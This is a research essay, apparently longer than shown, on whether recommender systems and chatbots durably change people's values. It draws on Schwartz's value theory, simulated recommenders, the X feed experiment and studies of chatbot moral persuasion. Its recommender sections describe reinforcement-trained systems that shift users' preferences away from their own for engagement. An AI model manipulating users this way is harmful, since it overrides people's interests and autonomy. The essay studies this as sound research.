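# Irreversible changes to how people form values under the influence of AI

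## What values are, how they change, and what makes a change irreversible

A person's values change over a lifetime, mostly slowly, under the influence of family, friends, schooling, work and the surrounding culture. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now another influence. Software chooses the posts and videos that billions of people see, and chatbots give advice, discuss politics and help write letters and essays. This shaping of what a person sees, considers or writes is called AI mediation. Some of its effects wear off within the hour. The question of irreversibility arises for effects that might last for years, or leave people unable or unwilling to return to what they valued before.

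There is little direct evidence on that question. Most experiments on AI influence last hours or weeks, and most measure opinions on particular issues. If a chatbot changes someone's view of a tax or a candidate, that does not by itself show that the person now cares about different things in life.

### Values, attitudes, preferences and beliefs

A woman who always buys fair-trade coffee believes that growers get a better price for it; a belief is something she takes to be true. She also has a favourable attitude to the fair-trade label, which is a view of one object. She prefers this coffee to the cheaper packet beside it, and a preference is a ranking of options. The value underlying all of this is fairness, which also guides how she votes and how she thinks housework should be divided.

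Now suppose she learns that the growers get no more than they did before. She gives up her belief, her attitude becomes less favorable, and she buys the cheap coffee. Her value has not changed, and it is the reason the news mattered to her. A different woman might buy the same cheap coffee because over several years she has come to care less about fairness and more about her own comfort. That change will also affect how she votes and how she behaves at home. A researcher who recorded only which coffee they bought could not tell the two women apart, and many experiments on AI influence record something similar.

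The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. He also counts them as beliefs, but they differ from factual beliefs, such as one about growers' pay, because they concern what is desirable and are bound up with emotion. In *Psychology and Value*, a survey of the field, Steinert (2023) points out that values are more central than attitudes to how people see themselves, and that people rarely question their values.

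Writers on AI often use "preference" broadly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), for example, describes layers of preferences, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity commitments up to values. This broad usage is fine, but it can lead readers to mistake evidence that momentary wants are easy to change for evidence that values are.

### Schwartz's map of values

Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle rest on similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. The ten fall roughly into four groups:

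| Group | Values in it | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people close by), universalism (care for all people and for nature) | Self-enhancement |

Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, shares something with both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values. Samples from 67 nations support the general arrangement. People differ greatly in which values they put first, but much less in which values they experience as conflicting. Schwartz (2022) calls conflicts such as the one between power and universalism near-universal.

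How people rank their values guides their choices. In a laboratory game that Schwartz ran with 90 participants, each player could give up a little money so that a partner would gain a lot. Of the players who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% did so, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other groups, including players who rated both high. So an influence could change what people do by making power more important to them, without weakening their benevolence.

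Researchers usually measure the ranking by questionnaire. Respondents read short portraits of people ("It is important to him to be rich") and mark how similar each one is to themselves. Because some people give high marks to everything, analysts then subtract each person's average. After that, a rise in one score forces a fall in another, so the subtraction itself produces part of the trade-off that studies report between opposed values. Schwartz's theory still predicts which values will fall, which the subtraction alone does not determine.

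### The slow hierarchy and the priorities of the moment

A person's hierarchy of values generally changes over years, but the values active in a particular judgment can change in minutes. A job offer may bring achievement to mind, and a car accident may bring security to mind. That value then carries more weight for a while, though the person's general outlook stays the same.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) found this difference with LLMs, the systems behind chatbots. In sessions that typically took half an hour, 200 American adults completed three rounds of reading a stranger's dilemma, writing advice and filling in a values questionnaire, with a new dilemma each round. Before writing their advice in the second round, 150 of them discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything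 or advocate any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals, chiefly self-enhancement, than those who had read the text, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. In the third round, which involved no AI, the gap shrank to nearly zero.

The experiment therefore shows a shift in active priorities but no sign of one in the underlying hierarchy. A single session cannot show whether a hundred such conversations would produce a more lasting change. Even a short-lived shift can matter, for example if the person signs a contract while it lasts.

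### How values form and change

Value formation is the process by which a person comes to hold, revise or drop values. It starts in the family, where children copy the people who matter to them, and each person's pattern of values becomes firmer in adolescence. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed two samples of Germans for 18 and 26 years and found that all four groups of values kept shifting until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Theorists had long assumed that values changed little after adolescence. The exact curves deserve some caution, because one sample consisted of peace activists and the other answered an older questionnaire that wasn't designed for Schwartz's theory. Still, the general result makes it hard to treat an adult's hierarchy of values as fixed.

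Much of the change in people's values comes from their circumstances. According to Schwartz, people tend to give more importance to values they can easily act on and less to those they can't. People whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for example, come to value self-direction more and conformity less. Philosophers call the lowering of values that are hard to act on adaptive preference. Wealth and safety follow the opposite pattern, since people who lack them value them more. Steinert describes a study that followed police recruits, students, and Poles who moved to Britain. The migrants' values changed most, and the researchers guessed that this was because migration affects so many parts of life at once. If they guessed right, an AI system that someone uses for news, advice, work and company deserves more attention than one used only for choosing films.

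Peers and arguments can also change values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments in which psychologists tried to change people's values. In one, participants saw an invented ranking of values attributed to their peers, read an essay supporting it and wrote down why their peers might think so. They then rated the favoured values higher and the opposite ones lower. Other experiments were based on the idea that values are often truisms, which people absorb without argument and so cannot easily defend. Participants who had worked through reasons for or against equality before reading an attack on it rated equality higher afterwards than those who had not. An argument can therefore unsettle a value, but reasoning about the value first can help protect it.

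Finally, people's own actions change them. Kanwal and Tran note that after making a choice, people tend to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. That finding concerns preferences, but choices also have longer-term effects. Someone who values adventure picks different friends, jobs and cities from someone who values security, and then adapts to the life those choices created.

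### Recommenders and language models

Two kinds of AI system matter most here. A recommender system chooses and orders content for each user. Its developers train it on records of past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to click on a given post, watch it to the end, like it or reply. The system combines these predictions into a score and shows the items that score highest, and the user's reactions become new training data. A large language model (LLM) converses, advises and writes. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. People then rate or compare its answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. They also train it on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Neither kind of training, in its standard form, measures what the user will value a year later. Any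 effect on values is therefore a by-product, which a company will find only if it looks for it. Kanwal and Tran similarly complain that most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, treats human preferences as fixed and leaves out how the systems themselves change them.

### What makes a change hard to undo

Many value changes reverse on their own. Steinert reports that Finnish students briefly gave more weight to security and less to openness after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, Sandal and Smith (2026) questioned twelve astronauts before, during and after missions of four to seven months. Scores for power and hedonism rose early in the mission and declined later, while scores for benevolence and security dropped and then recovered. Twelve people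 are too few to settle whether the scores returned fully to their starting levels, but they clearly moved in both directions. A value change can fail to reverse for at least five reasons.

A lasting shift in values may simply be fading slowly. Persistence is the share of a shift that remains once the influence has stopped, and researchers have seldom measured it for values. Russo and colleagues describe a half-hour exercise in which participants read that people are kinder than most of us think, recalled a kind act of their own and wrote an essay on why kindness matters. In one experiment, the importance they placed on caring for others rose by 0.53 standard deviations. In another, an effect of 0.43 remained after four weeks. Because these figures come from separate experiments, they do not give a rate of fading. Only two of the 25 experiments in the review followed up with participants weeks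 or months after the exercise.

A change in values may also persist after its cause is gone. This is called hysteresis, a term also used for steel that stays magnetic after the magnet is taken away. Schwartz and two colleagues, whose work Steinert summarises, found that the fall of the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe had no significant effect on values even five or six years later. This is weaker evidence of hysteresis than it seems, because a shift that takes thirty years to fade would look much the same after six. A field experiment on the social network X reported a related asymmetry between the effects of switching its feed algorithm on and switching it off.

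Then there is the person who could go back and does not want to. People are mostly content with the values they have, which is one reason why values are stable at all. The same contentment will protect a new value as soon as the person has made it his or her own. Someone who has come to prize status over friendship judges the change by what status offers, and finds little to regret. (Whether such approval makes the change a good one is a further matter.)

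Someone else may strongly want to go back but be unable to. Suppose a man lets an AI companion take the place of his friends, and after five years wishes he had friends again. His old friends have moved on, he is out of practice at making new ones, and the club where he used to meet them has closed. His values may have changed back without restoring the life that went with them. He may also stop wanting friends, since people tend to value things less when they can't have them.

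Children may have no earlier adult state to return to. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes childhood as the time when values are least settled and can shift within months. Even so, *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* reports that pupils in the first years of school already rank care for others highest and self-enhancement lowest, as adults usually do. But a girl who has talked to chatbots since she was six has no adult ranking of values from before the chatbots that anyone could restore. Comparing her with other people or with an earlier generation can't show what she would have valued without them.

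Irreversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how much of a change someone could undo, how long that would take, and how much effort and sacrifice it would require. People leave sects and emigrants go home, though doing so may take a decade and end a marriage. A shift that takes two years of effort to undo is reversible for most thirty-year-olds but hardly so for someone with two years to live. The extreme case is lock-in, a state in which ordinary evidence, argument or experience no longer produces any change.

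### An invented example

A small calculation shows how differently fading and hysteresis behave. All the numbers are made up. Suppose that a person talks to a chatbot once a week, that each conversation moves one attitude by 2 points, and that 10% of the accumulated shift fades every week. If x(t) is the shift after t weeks, then

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 2.

The shift grows quickly at first and then levels off at 20 points, where the weekly fading (10% of 20) equals the weekly push. When the conversations stop, the shift loses 10% of what remains each week. A little less than half is left after seven weeks, and eventually almost none.

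Suppose that once the shift passes 15 points, the person joins a group of like-minded people whose company adds another 2 points a week, and stays with them for as long as the shift is above 15. While both influences last, the rule becomes x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 4 and the shift rises towards 40. When the conversations end, the group still adds 2 points a week, so the shift falls back to 20 and stays there.

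Whether the shift lasts depends on when the conversations stop. If they stop after 13 weeks, the shift has reached 14.9 points and then fades away. One more conversation, no more persuasive than the others, brings it to 15.4 points in week 14, and the person joins the group. The shift then keeps rising to 20 points, even if the conversations stop that same week.

Undoing the change is possible but takes effort. Suppose a friend argues the other way every week. If the friend takes off 0.4 points a week, the shift settles at 16, the person never leaves the group, and the shift rises again once the friend stops. If the friend takes off a full point a week, the shift drops below 15 in the seventh week, the person leaves, and the rest of the shift fades without the friend's help. But suppose leaving is harder than joining, so that the person leaves only when the shift is below 5. Taking off a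 point a week then lowers it only to 10, and the friend would need to take off more than 1.5 points a week.

The example concerns an attitude, and real attitudes need not fade by a constant percentage or have sharp thresholds. But it shows how short experiments can mislead. Four weeks after the conversations end, the shift has fallen from 40 points to 33. A researcher who stopped measuring then would see the effect fading and could easily conclude, wrongly, that it would disappear.

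## Recommendation systems and the preferences of their users

Recommender systems learn from what people click, which depends partly on what the systems have already shown them. Over time, this feedback could change people's tastes. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with mathematics and simulated users, whose preferences they can define exactly. The large experiments on real users mainly measure political attitudes, and neither kind of research measures values.

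### How a system can gain by changing its users

Suppose Ana, a viewer on a video site, clicks on 50% of the cookery videos in her feed and 40% of the football videos. Each football video she is shown raises her chance of clicking on the next one by one percentage point, up to 80%, while her interest in cookery stays the same. A recommender that always picks the video she is most likely to click next will show her only cookery and get about 50 clicks from 100 videos. One that showed only football would be behind for the first 20 videos, catch up at the 21st and get about 72 clicks from the full 100.

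Engineers can train a recommender to maximise total clicks instead of the next click. They usually do this by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries different sequences of recommendations and training makes those that earned more clicks more likely. A click counts the same whether it came from a taste the user already had or one the recommender gave them. With Ana, training would favour football even if the program had no concept of her tastes and nobody at the company wanted her to become a football fan.

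Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why a platform can benefit more from one taste than another. There may be more content to satisfy it, or it may be stronger and so produce more engagement. They also note that recommenders have traditionally been designed to serve what the user wants now, but that training them for long-term engagement is a growing trend, with published work from YouTube and Meta, among others. When they wrote, nobody had measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have on preferences in practice.

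A short-sighted recommender can change people too. A year of cookery videos may well make Ana fonder of cooking, or sick of it. But training does not reward the system for causing such changes, so they are side effects that may or may not suit the company.

A platform's figures can also improve because different people start using it, even if no individual changes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. Someone looking only at averages might conclude that individual readers had become more extreme. The paper also distinguishes removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences would work against a user who developed an interest in football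 independently of the system.

### Simulated users whose preferences move

Testing this on people would mean deploying a system that might manipulate them, and researchers still could not observe their preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore simulated the users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and the user engages more with items close to that direction. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection of items, the user picks one, usually one of the more engaging ones, and the user's preference then shifts.

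The rule for that movement comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The simulated users lean towards tastes they expect future recommendations to satisfy, but still give some weight to their current tastes. They all started in roughly the same place on the circle. The researchers also made users' choices less random in some regions, so that a recommender could earn more by moving users to those regions.

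They compared a short-sighted recommender with one that RL had trained for long-term engagement. They then valued the items that users had picked in three ways:

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted recommender | RL recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

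The RL recommender did better by the usual measure, in the top row, by gathering users into one small region of the circle, far from where they began. Its users gained nothing from what they watched, judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Random recommendations, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, let preferences drift in the opposite direction.

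A company would not know the rule by which its users' preferences change, so the paper's main proposal is to learn it from records. A neural network takes a user's past offers and choices and estimates the user's current preference. The records don't include preferences themselves, so training adjusts the network's estimates until they make users' actual choices likely, given an assumed link between preferences and choices. The network can then help simulate a recommender that has not been deployed. In each round, the network estimates the user's preference, the new recommender makes an offer, and the simulation draws a choice, which is added to the history for the next round.

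After training on 7,500 histories, the network predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that had full knowledge of the rule. It also predicted the drift under random recommendations well, although it had not trained on them. It overestimated how well the RL recommender scored when judged by users' starting preferences, giving 1.28 instead of −0.08, but it still ranked that recommender below a version penalized for shifting its users' preferences.

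These results show that the incentive can operate and that a learned model could in principle detect its effects, but not how strongly it operates on people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which an RL system would act on the incentive, and they say that not every real setting is like this. They also built in the rule for how people change, so the results are not evidence for that rule. Real people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to what a feed is likely to offer, such as new beliefs about the world. A "preference" in the simulation is whatever explains the next choice, which is much closer to a passing want than to a value. The simulation also never switches the recommender off, so it does not show whether users would have drifted back.

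### Interests that run away and interests that come back

Whether they would drift back depends on how interests respond to exposure, and modellers disagree about that. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a simple case of self-reinforcing interest. A number μ stands for the user's interest in an item or a category, positive for liking and negative for dislike. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0 and 73% when μ is 1. Each time the item appears, interest moves by a small step δ:

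μ(t+1) = μ(t) + δ if the user clicks,

μ(t+1) = μ(t) − δ if the user does not.

Someone who is more likely than not to click will, on average, become more interested, which makes the next click even more likely. If δ is 0.01, it takes roughly 160 showings for μ to rise from 1 to 2, which raises the chance of a click to 88%. When μ is below zero, the same process lowers it. Jiang and colleagues prove that when interest reinforces itself in this way and the item keeps appearing, μ eventually diverges to plus or minus infinity.

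In this model the recommender controls only how fast the user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with 100 available items, five of which appeared at each of 5,000 steps. Interests drifted fastest when the recommender had data on which items the user would take to most quickly, and more slowly when it had data only on the user's current interests. Random recommendations also caused drift, but far less. Adding a little random noise to an otherwise accurate recommender sped up the drift, because it led to recommendations of items that the user could get hooked on faster. The best remedy was to keep adding new items and recommending them, so that no single item appeared repeatedly.

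How interest changes depends on the sign of δ. If each click lowers interest, because the viewer has had enough of the subject, then high interest tends to fall and low interest tends to recover. Jiang and colleagues included such items in their simulation, yet they state that interest in every item moves to an extreme. Their proof of permanent drift does not cover these items, because it requires high interest to keep rising on average.

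Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that nobody develops unlimited interest in one kind of content. Jiang and colleagues can partly answer this, because their theorems also hold when interest has upper and lower limits and gradually approaches one of them. But Curmei and colleagues also doubt any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content nearly all the time, and rescaling interest to fit between limits does not answer that objection.

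Curmei and colleagues base their own models on psychological findings. People tend to like what they have encountered often. In one experiment, each extra exposure to pictures of invented products raised ratings of the products' proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. People also turn towards things that were better than they expected and away from things that disappointed them. Pleasure also tends to wear off. In another study, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. When the researchers simulated the response to surprise, the simulated users went through cycles in which they grew keener on something, came to expect more of it, felt let down, got bored and moved on. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest checking for them in data from real platforms.

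Whether a change in preferences lasts depends mostly on whether something pulls people back to a baseline. Suppose that at every step a recommendation moves a person's preference 10% of the way towards the same content, and the baseline pulls it back by 1% of the distance it has moved. (Both rates appear in the simulations by Curmei and colleagues.) The preference settles 91% of the way to the content. When the recommendations stop, the remaining shift shrinks by 1% at each step, so half of the original shift is gone after 69 steps. Without the pull towards a baseline, the preference stays where the last recommendations left it. The model takes the baseline as fixed, but a person's baseline may itself follow habits acquired over years, in which case even a strong pull towards it would not restore the original preference.

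Another model, from *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), has no baseline. People's preferences move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Affinity for an item runs from −1 to 1. If it starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, showing the item 20 times raises it to 0.97. If it starts just below zero, repeated showings make it more and more negative. A recommender in this model needs very little information about its user, since anything she mildly likes will become a favourite if it appears often enough. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom has the opposite effect, and cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations.

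### Whether feeds narrow what people see

If interests did run away on real platforms, we would expect each person's feed to become narrower. The activist Eli Pariser gave this idea its popular name, the filter bubble, in 2011. The evidence for it is mixed. A study of MovieLens found that the range of films the site recommended to users shrank over time. Facebook's news feed ranking reduced people's exposure to opposing views by about 15%, though their own choices of what to click mattered more. Other researchers found that online services showed people more varied news than they would have found by themselves, and studies of Google Search and YouTube found little sign of filter bubbles.

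Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, trace part of the confusion to how researchers measure a filter bubble. They separate how much users differ from one another from how varied each user's own consumption is, and define a bubble's strength as the ratio of the first to the second. If everyone watches the same ten action films, users hardly differ, so by this measure there is almost no bubble, even though everyone's viewing is narrow. In their simulations, recommenders that relied on past behaviour weakened bubbles by drawing everyone towards the same popular items, without noticeably broadening what any one person consumed.

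The design of the recommender also matters. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a system that treats users' tastes as fixed, although its recommendations draw those tastes towards the items it shows. They found that the more such a system sticks to items that have already done well, the more it can polarise its users. The polarisation is a side effect of an ordinary learning method with no plan for the user's future. This result is mathematical, and the field studies do not clearly show that it happens in practice. A narrow feed also does not prove that anyone's preferences have changed, because people may choose the same things from a short list as from a long one.

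### Predictions that change what they predict

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A recommender's forecast of what someone will watch does affect what she watches, because it decides what appears on her screen. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this situation a name and a mathematical form. In ordinary machine learning, engineers look for the model with the smallest average error on data that come from a fixed source. In the performative case the data depend on the model in use. If D(θ) is the pattern of data that arises once people are living with model θ, then the performative risk of θ is

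PR(θ) = average error of θ on data from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that results from its own deployment.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A site predicts the chance f that a viewer will watch tonight's match, and promotes the match more prominently the higher f is. The true chance is 0.3 + 0.5f. The site starts with a prediction of 30%, the share who would watch without any promotion. With the promotion, 45% watch. Engineers retrain the model on this figure, and its new prediction leads 52.5% to watch. After more rounds of retraining, the prediction and the share who watch both settle at 60%. The prediction is now correct and stable. Nobody set out to steer the viewers, but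 twice as many watch as would have without the promotion.

If the site instead predicts 100%, 80% watch, so the prediction is 20 points too high. But its average squared error (counting a viewer who watches as 1 and one who does not as 0) is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the correct prediction of 60%. A group that splits 80 to 20 is easier to predict than one that splits 60 to 40, and here that lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Choosing the model with the lowest error after deployment would therefore select the one that influences viewers most.

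Accurate predictions are not evidence that a system leaves people unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to build predictors that shape events and make forecasts that no practical statistical test can distinguish from the outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a prediction can also make itself false, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers to another road.

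None of this requires anyone's preferences to change. The viewers may watch the match only because it is at the top of the page, and stop once it is moved elsewhere. An online essay, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, nevertheless applies the idea to values. It argues that firms profit from predictable customers, so systems that can steer people will tend to simplify what those people want. For instance, an AI assistant might improve its score by narrowing a man's tastes until he always orders a burger and fries.

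One of the researchers behind the simulation by Carroll and colleagues replied in the comments that the most profitable user need not be a predictable one, because clickbait can win a click today and make that person's later behaviour harder to predict. The researcher added that the mathematics of performative prediction mostly covers a single step, whereas values change over many steps, which reinforcement learning describes more naturally. Both points seem right. Performative prediction explains how a system can come to look accurate by influencing people, but explaining a gradual change in what they care about also requires a model of how people change.

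### The experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran the experiment that bears most directly on whether a recommender's effects outlast its use. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts and changed the order. The researchers, working without the company's help, recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

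The design amounts to two experiments. In one, some of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed were randomly assigned to switch the algorithm on. In the other, some of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed were randomly assigned to switch it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's attitudes to policy and current news in a conservative direction. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable,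 and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, if anything in a conservative direction. The group whose algorithm was switched off was three times as large as the other, large enough that a shift back of 0.12 standard deviations would have been clear.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. They recorded the contents of participants' feeds and found that the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about 20% and of liberal posts by 3%, and cut posts from news organisations by 58%. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative political activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds held 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had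 never switched, though this comparison covers only the small minority who installed a browser extension. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen posts from the accounts they had begun to follow under the algorithm. People who switched the algorithm off went on following the same kinds of accounts as before.

If this is right, it is a case of hysteresis, and part of what persists is the list of accounts a user follows, which is stored on a company's servers. The user could shorten that list in an afternoon, but may not want to, having chosen to follow those accounts.

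### Testing the explanation

The two results come from different people. The 24% who had been using the chronological feed had chosen to change a default setting. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and they used X more, especially for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the asymmetry remained. They also used background characteristics to predict who would have picked the chronological feed, but this prediction did not explain who responded to a switch. People who change default settings may still differ in ways that questionnaires do not measure, such as how much they want control. The researchers accept that such differences could contribute to the asymmetry.

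More importantly, the experiment did not put any participant on the algorithm and then take them off it. The conclusion that the algorithm's effect persists assumes that it had once changed the default users' attitudes as it changed the newcomers', that it had led the default users to follow new accounts, and that these accounts kept their attitudes in place after they switched the algorithm off. The experiment supports the first two assumptions only by analogy with other people, and it did not test the third on anyone. The default users' attitudes may never have changed much, leaving nothing to reverse, or they may have begun to return too slowly to detect in seven weeks.

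Some outside evidence suggests that the accounts people follow can shape their attitudes. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, found that people who spent more time on social media became somewhat more conservative. Exposure to progressive creators moved policy attitudes to the left by comparison. These findings make the proposed mechanism more believable, but they do not show how long such effects last.

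The X experiment also provides only indirect evidence about values. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) changed in either group. The shifts in opinion came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly shifted. An opinion about Zelensky is clearly an attitude. Policy priorities are closer to values, because someone who puts crime first may have begun to care more about security, but they may also just have read more posts about crime. In comments gathered by Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra interpreted the findings as shifts on particular issues within people's existing outlooks. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that nobody knows whether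 the effect lasts, grows or fades over longer periods.

### Switching off on Meta and re-ranking on X

Before this experiment, the main evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched a large number of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content of the feeds and led people to use the platforms less, but the academics found no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

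That result is consistent with two explanations, because the Meta researchers tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off. The algorithm may never have influenced these attitudes, or it may have influenced them earlier and the effect lasted. The X experiment makes the second explanation worth taking seriously, but it cannot show that the same thing happened on Facebook, where the content, the users and the owner's aims were different.

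In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less polarised. In a 2020 experiment, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues think these results support their explanation, since leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. The results also count against anything as strong as lock-in, because if attitudes change once the posts stop, something outside the person was helping to maintain them.

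Researchers have also changed the ranking itself. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move political posts up or down in people's feeds on X if the posts expressed any of eight attitudes, among them hostility to the other party, support for political violence and general social distrust. This altered affective polarization, which X's own algorithm had left unchanged in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. The findings are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues varied the amount of one kind of post, whereas switching on X's algorithm brings in entertainment, activists and popular posts all at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the other party may be too rigid to shift in a few weeks. But the re-ranking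 result shows that these feelings can shift during a fairly short experiment, so rigidity can be at most part of the reason they did not change in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

Re-ranking is also relevant to the incentive that Ana's case illustrates. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods, four of them designed to reduce polarization, on 9,386 social media users. It reports a reduction in polarization without a loss of engagement. If this result holds up, a platform can change how its ranking affects people without losing their attention.

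No experiment has yet shown whether the shift in attitudes on X persists because of the accounts people follow or because the people themselves have changed. In a better test, researchers would switch the algorithm on for two months for people who use the chronological feed, then switch it off. For a random half of them, the researchers would also restore the list of accounts they followed at the start. If only that half returned to its earlier attitudes over the following year, the list was sustaining the change, and a platform could offer a button to undo it. If neither half returned, the change would no longer depend on the feed, and such a button would not reverse it.

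## Persuasion in conversation and how long its effects last

A feed can change which arguments people come across, but a chatbot can also reply to each person's own reasons and objections for as long as they keep typing. Researchers have tested how persuasive these conversations are, and how long the effects last, by instructing LLMs to change people's minds and then questioning the same people again weeks or months later.

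The claim that such changes last dates to 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. GPT-4 argued with people who believed conspiracy theories, tailoring its arguments to each person, and the researchers followed up two months later. Conspiracy theories are beliefs about facts, but two experiments from 2026 examined people's judgments of right and wrong, which are closer to values.

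### Two chatbots with moral theories

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall. Participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, before giving a verdict. Two weeks after that, participants answered the same dilemmas alone again. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people recruited.

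Each dilemma asks whether a harmful act is appropriate. In ten of them the act would do a great deal of good, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten it would do much less good, and both theories reject it. The standard method turns the answers into two scores. If I is the share of acts a person rejects in the first ten dilemmas, and C the share in the other ten, then

U = C − I (utilitarian inclination),

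D = I / (1 − U) (deontological inclination).

Someone who rejects five acts in the first ten and nine in the other ten has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83.

Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. The utilitarian group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on U. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, about three-fifths and three-quarters of their original size.

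In Lyu and colleagues' study, the deontological group lost 28% of its gain and the utilitarian group lost 19%, and only the first loss was statistically significant. They conclude that the deontological shift faded slightly while the utilitarian one stayed stable. That conclusion is too strong, because a significant loss in only one group does not show that the two losses differ. With about 60 people in each group, they may well not differ.

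Everyone in this experiment talked to a persuasive LLM. Because people were randomly assigned to one of the chatbots, the chatbots are the most likely cause of the gap between the groups, though 34 people dropped out, which could have skewed it. No group answered the dilemmas three times without talking to a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the later movement comes from repetition. The same researchers ran a second experiment, with 274 Americans, that included a group without an LLM. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations and the utilitarian chatbot raised U by 0.67. This confirms the immediate effect, but the second experiment had no follow-up.

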